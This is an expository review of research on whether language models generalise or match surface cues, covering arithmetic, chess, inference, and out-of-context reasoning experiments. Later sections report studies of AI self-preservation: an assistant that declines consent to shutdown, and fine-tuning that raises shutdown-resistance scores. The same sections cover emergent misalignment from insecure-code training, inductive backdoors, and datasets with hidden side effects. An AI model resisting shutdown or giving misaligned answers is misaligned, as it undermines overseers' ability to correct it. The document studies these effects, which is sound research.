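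The best control for difficulty is to compare unusual bases with each other. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% on addition in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Base 9 is barely harder than base 8, but base 8 is much more common in writing about computers. The 59-point gap is difficult to explain unless the model depends partly on familiar text.

Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's step-by-step score on base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4%. The lower score therefore doesn't show that it was unable to add in base 9, since it could use most of the method once it had seen it applied. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could also adapt if they had enough time, but they didn't test any people.

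The developers had not disclosed the models' sizes, so these results can't show the effect of size. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work by others in which larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when a task contradicted familiar text, because the larger models relied more on that text.

### Questions written after the training cut-off

Another way to rule out memorisation is to ask questions that nobody had written when developers collected the training data. The proofs of open problems discussed earlier are the extreme case. For routine tests, researchers write new questions that resemble an old set. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe one such set, GSM1K, which imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K and has been kept private by its makers.

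This design corresponds to the 85% in the worked example. It measures the benefit of having seen the questions, but new questions in an old style contain the same cues. A new question can also be a close copy of an old one, and its writer may unintentionally make it harder or easier.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent to be in its training data, corrupting the prompts a little more each time. Its performance collapsed suddenly on the poem but declined gradually on the BBC text. This suggests that a sudden collapse may be a sign of memorisation.

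Djiré and colleagues applied this idea to eight open models that write code. They measured a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in accuracy from one level of corruption to the next. StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was part of its training data. QwenCoder, with 14 billion, stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Models of almost the same size can therefore differ greatly in how much they seem to depend on exact wording. But a large drop may also mean, as Djiré and colleagues point out, that the model never knew enough to handle the altered problem. A small drop is ambiguous too, because a model that does badly from the start has little accuracy to lose.

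### Chess positions from familiar to bizarre

Pleiss and colleagues sorted chess positions into three groups of 500 by how likely they were to be in a model's training data, rather than dividing questions into seen and unseen. The familiar positions appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the near-familiar positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side, and the researchers kept only positions that were not in the database. For the scattered positions, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

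The rules are the same in every position. A model that has learned them may play badly on a strange board, but it shouldn't break the rules more often. These are the percentages of illegal moves:

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
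| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The GPT rows count moves that the model wrote as a start and end square. The other two use standard chess notation.)

The scattered column exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity. The player to move is in check in 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check must get out of it, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. Even with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 broke the rules in 21.9% of scattered positions when it was in check, but only 0.9% when it was not. Its remaining errors were mostly in check positions, and the familiar group has too few of these, just two, to tell whether it would have handled check better there. The figure for Claude is too high for another reason. 200 of its 500 replies on scattered boards hit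 a length limit set by the researchers. Without those replies, its rate was 54.3%.

The near-familiar positions make a fairer comparison, because few of them involve check and almost all the pieces are still on the board. With little or no reasoning, every model broke the rules much more often in these positions than in familiar ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning never broke the rules in them, but its moves were still worse than in familiar positions, losing an average of about 0.70 pawns compared with 0.09.

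Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they already know. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as large on scattered boards as on familiar ones without reasoning, and about 25 times as large with it, so reasoning helped more on familiar boards in relative terms. In absolute terms, it helped more on scattered boards, where the loss fell by about 5.5 pawns, compared with about 0.4 on familiar ones.

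Differences in difficulty probably explain some of the remaining gap. Leela, a specialised chess network, lost about 4 hundredths of a pawn in its best group and 54 in its worst. No people took the test. The researchers cite a study in which players detected checks almost perfectly in an unfamiliar notation, but detecting checks is a much simpler task. The models read each board from a line of text, and a fair human test would require people to do the same.

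### A hidden rule that reverses

People took the test that Zeng and Wang (2026) designed in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. It is a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "zir". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and earns $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Every 15 to 32 turns, all the correct answers reverse without warning.

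Suppose the answer to both "baf" and "zir" has been "left". The hidden rule then switches, and the player says "left" to "baf" and earns nothing. If "zir" comes next, the player's experience with that word still points to "left", but the correct answer is now "right". The first appearance of another word after a switch is therefore a conflict item. A player can get it right by inferring that the rule has reversed, but not by learning each word separately. Memorised text doesn't help, because the words are meaningless and change from session to session.

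Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player got these items right significantly more than half the time. They tested eleven pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. The share of sessions showing inference rose with the logarithm of model size (correlation 0.83). Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed inference more often than the open ones, though the researchers had only 27 sessions from them. Overall, models showed inference in a significantly smaller share of sessions than humans did.

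The trend with size is good evidence that larger models infer the rule more often, but the measure probably exaggerates how much more. In a session with 12 switches, a player needs at least 10 correct answers to pass. A model with 75% accuracy would pass 39% of sessions and one with 90% accuracy would pass 89%, so a modest gain in accuracy can look like a new ability.

The comparison with people is less secure. The researchers excluded 17 of their 58 human sessions because overall accuracy was below 80%, while models only had to learn the words at better than chance. A person with perfect memory who relearned all four words after every switch would make four mistakes in about 23 turns and score 83%, so a few slips would take them below 80%. Someone who inferred the reversal would make one mistake per switch and score about 96%. The cut-off therefore mostly removed people who did not infer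 the rule. If all 17 counted as failures, the human share would be 29% lower.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' internal activity which version of the rule was in force. They trained it on activity for some of the words and tested it on the others. It was right 85.0% of the time in sessions that showed inference and 75.4% in the other sessions. The models that inferred the rule seem to have represented it more independently of the words.

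Many of these models were evidently large enough to make the inference but had not learned to do so from ordinary text. The pretrained models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions. Fine-tuning on other sessions of the same game, with different words, raised the share to 76.1% without any increase in model size. With training that only made the models represent the rule more consistently across situations, and never rewarded correct predictions, the share reached 43.2%.

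### Could enough cues pass any test?

With enough cues, a model could pass every one of these tests if the list of questions were fixed, since a table of answers would be enough. But when researchers can generate new questions at will, the table soon becomes too large to store, as it does for subtraction and for chess, which has about 10⁴³ possible positions.

Each of the sceptic's cues therefore has to cover a huge number of cases. But a cue that works in positions nobody has seen, such as "if the king is in check, move it, block the check or capture the attacker", is one of the rules of chess. If a set of cues gave the right answer after every change a researcher could devise, the sceptic and the believer would predict the same answers and could disagree only about what happens inside the network. The sceptic has to name the cue in advance and say where it will fail, or the objection can't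 be tested. The believer has a similar obligation and can't blame every failure on the difficulty of the task.

The objection is more serious for tests that developers can train on. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 word problems, each made by adding one condition to an existing problem. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added conditions.

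The same could be true of the models that Zeng and Wang fine-tuned, which may have learned only to reverse everything after one surprise. Researchers could test this by changing the game so that only two of the four words reverse. A model with that habit would keep reversing the other two as well after every switch, while a model that had learned to work out the rule from the evidence would make this mistake at first, then stop.

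## Tests of whether a model finds a rule its training examples never state

A model that passes a conflict test on subtraction may still have learned the rule from one of the many pages that explain it. Tests of out-of-context reasoning prevent this by using a fact that the researcher makes up after the model's pretraining. The researcher fine-tunes the model on examples that follow from the fact but never state it, then asks about the fact with none of the examples in the prompt. Surface cues are little help because the questions don't look like the training examples.

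### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave five real cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short examples, each giving only the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another place. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. The cities mentioned by their real names were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't find the answer by picking a close neighbour. They also added random errors of up to 200 km so that the distances wouldn't match any the model had memorised.

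A distance from Sydney only places the city on a large circle. Three distances from well-separated cities would usually determine its location, but no training example gave three together. The model had to build up the answer through many separate adjustments to its parameters.

The fine-tuned model named the right city 56% of the time, on average over ten training runs. It could also use the answer to pick a common food in City 50337. Given five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

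A model might answer "Paris" because Paris is famous, so the researchers compared how often the model named Paris for City 50337 with how often it named Paris for any of the code names. A model that had learned only that the code names stood for these five cities would name Paris equally often in both cases. For the multiple-choice questions, the control was GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model beat both controls. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt and asked the original GPT-3.5 the same questions, without having it write out its reasoning. It did no better than the controls. So the fine-tuned model probably worked out the city during training, rather than by recalling examples when asked.

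The hidden city's fame still affected the model's answers. When the city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the researchers used only large, well-known cities. The model could find roughly the right region and name the most famous city there, but it did not show that it could find any point on a map. It was also bad at estimating distances from City 50337 to places less than 2,000 km away, although someone who knew that the city was Paris would find the distance to Brussels easier to estimate than the distance to Sydney. The researchers think the model had trouble giving distances shorter than any in its training examples.

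### Functions and coins

For another task, Treutlein and colleagues gave random six-letter names to 19 simple functions. About half of the examples showed a function's name, one input between −99 and 98, and the output, while the rest covered variations such as the sum of two functions. With only 198 possible inputs, each appearing about 13 times per function, GPT-3.5 could have learned the basic examples by storing a table of outputs. However, it could also write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, which such a table doesn't contain. It could also work out the input from the output, though every example went from input to output. To check that the model wasn't just recognising very common functions, they repeated the experiment with unusual constants, and it still did well on functions such as *x* + 883.

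The coin task depends even more on combining examples. Each training example reports a single flip of one of four named coins, and one flip gives almost no information about a coin's bias. In 100 flips, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time averages 70 heads, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time averages 80, with a standard deviation of 4. The likely head counts overlap, and telling these two coins apart nine times out of ten takes at least 122 flips.

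When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins leaned further. The researchers could tell which coins a model had seen from the strength of that preference alone for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had evidently combined well over a hundred flips, but they were poor at stating the result. They had also learned too strong a bias, predicting heads in the training task more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect OpenAI's post-training or its fine-tuning service.

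A code name may make these tasks easier, because the model can attach the fact to the name. In a version without names, each example contained three input-output pairs from one of two hidden functions, and the model then had to identify the two functions. The model did better than the controls but was wrong most of the time.

Results varied a lot even between similar items. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined *x* + 5 correctly, usually giving *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of message Python prints when someone forgets to call a function. An average over 19 functions therefore combines clear successes with complete failures. Wen and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining checkpoint also matters.

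### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The researchers also trained GPT-4 on the same data for every task except the named functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on all four remaining tasks. On three of them, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task, so its advantage came from how well it could use the hidden fact. The researchers had chosen the settings using GPT-3.5 alone, which if anything favoured that model. On the coin task, GPT-4 could tell a biased coin from a fair one, which GPT-3.5 could not, but it was no better at saying how biased a coin was.

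Treutlein and colleagues say that this isn't a study of scale. OpenAI has not published either model's architecture or how its fine-tuning service works, and both could differ between the two models. The researchers call for the same tests on a single model family.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained two other closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and always wrongly, and Axolotl uses words beginning with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these habits. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies showed one of the habits, and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It failed to identify the other two, and GPT-4o mini identified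 none.

The one success is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies. The training data had also stated the rule "Pangolin speaks German", so the model only had to connect that rule with an example. Imran and colleagues point out that it might have done this by inference (these replies are in German, Pangolin speaks German, so I am Pangolin) or because German text had become associated with the name. Asking which chatbot would not have written the replies could distinguish these explanations, since association alone would suggest Pangolin, the wrong answer.

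They suspect that GPT-4o succeeded because it is larger. They also cite earlier studies of a simpler task, in which models had to draw a conclusion from a fact stated in the training data. Accuracy on that task rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. These studies are better evidence about the effect of size, but they did not test whether models can discover unstated facts.

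### Old bird names and dry economics

In the tests described so far, researchers ask the model about the hidden fact, but a model may also act on something it has inferred when nobody asks about it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered a request for a bird species with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. Afterwards it often behaved as if it were living in that century. For example, it said the US had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

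The researchers explain this, after the fact, by comparing three ways the model could have accounted for the examples. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only obsolete names. A nineteenth-century speaker would, and so would an assistant that becomes a nineteenth-century speaker only when the subject is birds. For those two, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{always} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{birds only} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{always})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{birds only})} \times \frac{P(\text{always})}{P(\text{birds only})}$$

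Both explanations fit the examples equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the choice depends entirely on how probable each explanation was under the model before it saw the examples. Pretraining data contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but presumably nobody who talks like one only when discussing birds. The broad explanation is therefore not necessarily the deeper one, since the narrow explanation correctly described what the researchers had trained the model to do.

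This result is weaker evidence than the city test. Old bird names, telegraphs and a country of 38 states all occur in the same old books, so the model may have learned only that they go together, whereas no book connects City 50337 with Paris. But cue-matching, as usually understood, needs a cue in the question, and a question about the number of states contains no old bird name. The fine-tuning had changed what the model assumed about the date, and the date of writing influences a great deal of text, often without being stated.

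Political views provide a similar test. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were written in dry academic prose with a right-wing slant, a left-wing slant or neither. The model trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most unrelated topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely changed, which suggests the shift was political and not just a side effect of fine-tuning. The effect also appeared in Gemma-3, an open model from Google. Unexpectedly, the control answers, which were meant to be balanced, moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

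The most extreme outputs are harder to interpret. On questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score also rose on questions designed to draw out hard-left views, from 0.11 to 0.31, not far below the left-leaning model's 0.37. So part of the change was a general increase in extreme answers of any kind. Graham and colleagues think the models adopt particular personas instead of becoming purely right-wing or left-wing.

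Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt also shifted its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but by less. The link between economic opinions and other opinions must therefore have been in GPT-4.1 already. The difference in strength is less informative, because the fine-tuned model had seen 200 examples four times each.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) found no clear sign that models infer a typical fan's politics from team preferences. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. If the models had made this inference, the first should have become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' answers shifted from the original's, but in much the same way and in no clear partisan direction.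 Some of the shift may have been noise. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain one of its ratings on abortion, it answered, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Both models may also have simply learned to express opinions, since the original model usually responds that it has none.

One training run for each set of teams doesn't show whether a larger model would have made the connection. The result does show why a study needs two opposite training sets. If Terry had trained only the southern model, Terry might have reported that liking southern teams increased support for gun rights, without finding that liking coastal teams also increased it.

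### Insecure code and the size of the model

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behavior more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them, and the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

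The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained model that had not been post-trained, and changed only the labels on the conversation. When the insecure code was labeled "Assistant", 58% of answers were misaligned, compared with under 6% when it was labeled "User_2". With secure code, the figures were below 3% for both labels. The code was the same under both labels, so the model seems to have learned something about the character who wrote it, and the "Assistant" label seems to have made that character affect its answers much more.

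Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 open models as well as GPT-4o. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and compared it with the same model trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can make behaviour a little worse. The models completed neutral openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The numbers below are how many points lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

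| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34* | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent loss | no consistent loss |

Only the two post-trained models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect in both runs. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, which has an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and loss was 0.67. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, every open model they tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

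This is the best evidence that larger models generalize more broadly from narrow training, but most of it compares models from different developers. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet the post-trained one lost an average of 3.74 points, compared with 1.82 for the other. Models that behaved better to begin with also lost more, even after allowing for size. The fairest comparison Schreiber and Goldstein cite comes from an earlier study of one model family, in which medical training made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned but at most 9% of Qwen3-8B's.

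Small models can pick up broad habits from narrow data too. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other topics. They found these datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them had the same side effect in all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The figure was 85% for datasets that made a model act as if it were in the nineteenth century.

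Side effects showed no sign of becoming more common with model size. More than 90% of the datasets produced them in the Llama models, which have 1 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 82% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. However, this comparison is biased towards small models, because the search kept datasets that had worked on a small model. Ye and colleagues also report that many of the effects are modest and that some disappear when they repeat the training. Some effects also have a simple explanation. Fine-tuning often made models answer questions about being shut down that they would otherwise have refused with a stock reply, and this alone raised their scores for resisting shutdown.

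So no minimum model size holds for every kind of training data. When a small model trained on insecure code shows no effect, the result may also depend on the measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a single rate can hide changes in particular behaviours. It also warns that using a single rate can lead researchers to mistake lost ability for a real change in behaviour.

The form of the training data matters more than one would expect from the persona explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, they also measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Answers tended to be less misaligned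 when the question was further from the training data (average correlation −0.73). Part of this correlation may arise because open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer and were also closer to most of the training sets.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports another effect of a surface feature. A few harmless examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the responses. If a change in character depends on formatting and length, it seems less likely that the model has inferred something about whoever wrote the training data. Still, neither result explains why training on insecure code should affect an answer about friendship at all.

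### One added direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer a simpler account of what fine-tuning does in many of these experiments. At each layer, a language model represents each token by a list of numbers, *h*. A cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, which add something to that list:

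$$h_{\text{new}} = h + BAx$$

Here *x* is the layer's input, so the addition can be different for every token. In these experiments it could have combined up to 64 independent directions. To see how many it used, the researchers compared the additions at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. In effect, the fine-tuning had learned

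$$h_{\text{new}} \approx h + c\,v$$

where *v* is a fixed direction and *c* is the size of the push. The researchers then discarded the matrices and trained a single constant vector from scratch. On the city and function tasks, and on a task about risk, it did as well as LoRA or better.

In the risk task, a model learns to always choose the safer of two options, though neither is labelled as safer, and afterwards describes itself as cautious. A push towards "caution" would affect both the choices and the description, so the description may not reflect self-knowledge. The words closest to the learned direction included "cautious", "lowering" and their equivalents in several other languages.

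Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that many parts of the network use this representation. Training finds a direction that activates it, which changes the model's answers wherever the concept matters. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this account to models trained on insecure code.

The evidence comes mainly from one model, Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers applied LoRA to all its layers instead of one, the model failed the city and function tests almost completely, so the explanation may not describe how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed them. The vectors were also less consistent than the word "concept" implies. The obvious way to make the model treat "City 12345" as London is to add the difference between its representations of the two names. This worked in early layers, but the vectors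 learned in training pointed in quite different directions from that difference, and often from one another when the researchers repeated the training.

Different kinds of training data also produce different misalignment directions, so they don't all activate a single idea of "evil." Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions learned from bad medical advice and odd artistic tastes, both in chat form, scored 0.80, but those learned from the same medical advice in chat form and as code scored only 0.46. In another model, removing the direction learned from insecure code made a copy trained on medical advice more misaligned.

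### Whether one direction is shallow

A constant vector can't perform geographic or arithmetic reasoning. If fine-tuning adds only such a vector, a sceptic can argue the model learned nothing deep from the distances and only found a setting that makes the examples more probable.

But ordinary words also enter a language model as constant vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers, which the network looks up first. The name "Paris" enters this way too, and that doesn't show that a model's knowledge of Paris is shallow. In the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only where the code name appeared, so it worked much like a definition of a new word. The knowledge was in the rest of the network, which could link that word to a distance, a country or a dish.

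This makes the success on unfamiliar questions stronger evidence that the pretrained network uses shared information about places to answer questions about both distances and food. Training selected the vector only because it improved predictions of distances and directions. If the model used separate cues for distances and food, we would not expect the vector to produce the right food, but it often does. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where adding trained vectors improved pretrained models nearly as much as retraining all their parameters. Such vectors could not contain a method for solving problems, so most of the method must already have been in the pretrained models.

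The account also fits GPT-3.5's failures. The model had trouble with functions such as −5*x* + 3, which would rarely have appeared as a unit in its training text, and it replaced Ankara with a more famous city. The account fits its success with *x* + 883 less well, unless the model represents "add" and "883" separately and can combine them.

The timing of misalignment is a bigger difficulty. If a model learned to write insecure code by activating a malicious character, misalignment in other areas should appear along with the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually appeared later. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment elsewhere. With medical advice, the skill and the misalignment appeared much closer together. Perhaps the model first learns the narrow habit and only later drifts towards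 a broader one, in which case the malicious character is not what made the task learnable.

If fine-tuning mostly activates existing concepts, larger models should do better at these tests because they learned more concepts in pretraining. A small model that already has the right concept should do about as well as a large one. The tests would then measure which concepts a model learned in pretraining, and reveal little about whether it can form one it lacks. Huang and colleagues' comparison task comes closer to testing that, because the models had to learn the secret order of the tokens from scratch during pretraining. Larger models could do this when the examples were rarer. But the researchers tested only whether the models could compare new pairs, and did not ask them to state the order.

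## Tracing answers back to the training text

Researchers study what a model relies on when it answers an ordinary question using what it learned in pretraining by starting from an answer and looking for the training texts that did the most to make it likely. The tests with City 50337 and insecure code can't show this because they add something new to a finished model.

Suppose a model answers 8 to 68 − 60. If it matched surface cues, a text such as a list of basketball scores containing 68 and 60 should influence the answer most. If it learned to subtract, worked subtraction problems with quite different numbers should have the most influence. If it memorised the answer, a page containing that exact problem should. Most texts about subtraction share both words and method with the question, so they do little to show whether the model matched cues or learned to subtract.

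### What an influence function estimates

Nobody can retrain a model without each of billions of texts in turn, so researchers estimate each text's effect from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the estimate cheap enough for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

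Here *z* is a training text, *θ* is the list of the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the model's loss on that text. ∇*L* gives the rate at which this loss rises as each parameter increases. Training on *z* moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The quantity under study, *f*, is usually the log-probability of the answer given the question, and ∇*f* gives the rate at which it rises with each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any change that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

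The formula approximates the effect of retraining with an added example, which can be calculated exactly for a model with a single parameter. This model always predicts the value of its parameter, and its loss is half the squared error. After training on 100 numbers with an average of 10, its parameter is 10. The curvature of the loss is 1, so the number 20 has an influence of 20 − 10 = 10 on the parameter, and adding one copy of it to the training data should raise the parameter by about 10/100 = 0.1. Retraining gives 1,020/101, or about 10.099, a rise of 0.099. The estimate is close because the loss is quadratic and the trained parameter minimizes it.

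A language model's loss isn't shaped like a simple bowl, and developers stop training before it reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues explain that for such a network, the formula approximates only how the model would change if it fitted *z* a little better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of the network, such as the formation of a complex circuit. This is a serious gap, because learning a rule may be such a reorganisation. The scores concern the texts that support an answer in the finished model, which may not be the ones that first taught it the rule.

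### A plea not to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a person asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the smallest model, all 20 of the most influential texts shared short runs of tokens with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". The top texts for the largest model had few words in common with the query but shared a theme, the wish to stay alive or keep going. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew can't stay, though this text also shares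 the phrase "I enjoy" with the assistant's reply. In the second most influential, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake.

Other queries gave similar contrasts. The researchers chose these examples from near the top of each model's list:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to make many paperclips, thinking like a superintelligent agent | The word "paper" over and over | An essay on machines that become self-aware |
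| How many hair clips did Natalia sell in two months? | A lawsuit about the clips on a lift | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| Finish a search program in Python with disguised variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | The same kind of search program in Java |
| A joke answer that makes Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | A satirical article about Brexit |
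| "Inflation is often measured using" | A textbook passage that gives the answer | Study notes that give the answer |

The best evidence comes from translation, because English, Korean and Turkish share few words. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown query and for a sentence about the composition of water. They translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English texts again. Their influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. The researchers tested only two queries this way, though, and a small model may know too little Korean for any text to help it much.

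Both kinds of dependence also appeared within the largest model. In one query, an assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". When the researchers counted influence only through the upper third of the layers, the most influential text was a passage on business management that contained those three words. The most influential text through the middle third was an essay on why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off. Influence was mostly in the middle layers for mathematics and programming queries and mostly in the upper layers for famous quotations.

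The assistant seems to have copied little of its ordinary answers directly from the training text. The researchers searched the texts that shared the most words with each answer, where copies should be easiest to find, and found no clear case of copying. As a check, they ran queries that quoted famous passages, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top 100 texts all contained nearly identical passages.

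### How much the size comparison can bear

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small model because a larger assistant had written many of the answers, including the refusal to be shut down. The 810-million-parameter model might never have produced anything like them. The analysis therefore looked for texts that would raise that model's probability of producing an unlikely string of words, and texts containing the same words are an obvious way to do that. The contrast largely disappears on simple factual queries, such as the one about inflation, which a small model can probably answer too.

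The researchers also dropped texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. For each text, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values, and they dropped the text if this ratio was above 2/3. If *k* tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is 1/√*k*, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The filter therefore removed texts that mattered because of one or two tokens, and these texts are the best candidates for cue-matching. The researchers left open whether such texts reflect an error in the method or something real.

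The top-ranked texts may also be unrepresentative of the rest. For most queries, the researchers scanned at least 10 million sequences, only a fraction of the training data, and 20 texts are at most 0.0002% of the sequences scanned. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, so most of the influence often came from texts outside the top 1%. If a model learned a rule from a great many texts, it is possible that none of them would rank near the top.

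Larger models may rely less on any one text. Grosse and colleagues give scores for their smallest and largest models in seven pairs of examples, and the small model's score is higher every time, by a factor of between 2 and 27. But a model that already gives an answer a high probability has less to gain from another text, which could produce the same difference. The finding that larger models generalise more abstractly rests mostly on people reading examples. It fits the view that larger models learn deeper patterns, but it doesn't measure how much deeper.

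### The same words in reverse order

Word order, a surface feature, mattered a great deal even in the largest model. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much different made-up training sentences would help the model to complete it. Rewordings helped as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" helped much less. Deleting everything but the name from that sentence did not change its influence, so the little it had came from the name alone.

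The same effect appeared in translation. When the query was an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, almost all of the 100 most influential texts also had the English first. Swapping the two languages in those texts cut their influence, usually by a factor of at least ten.

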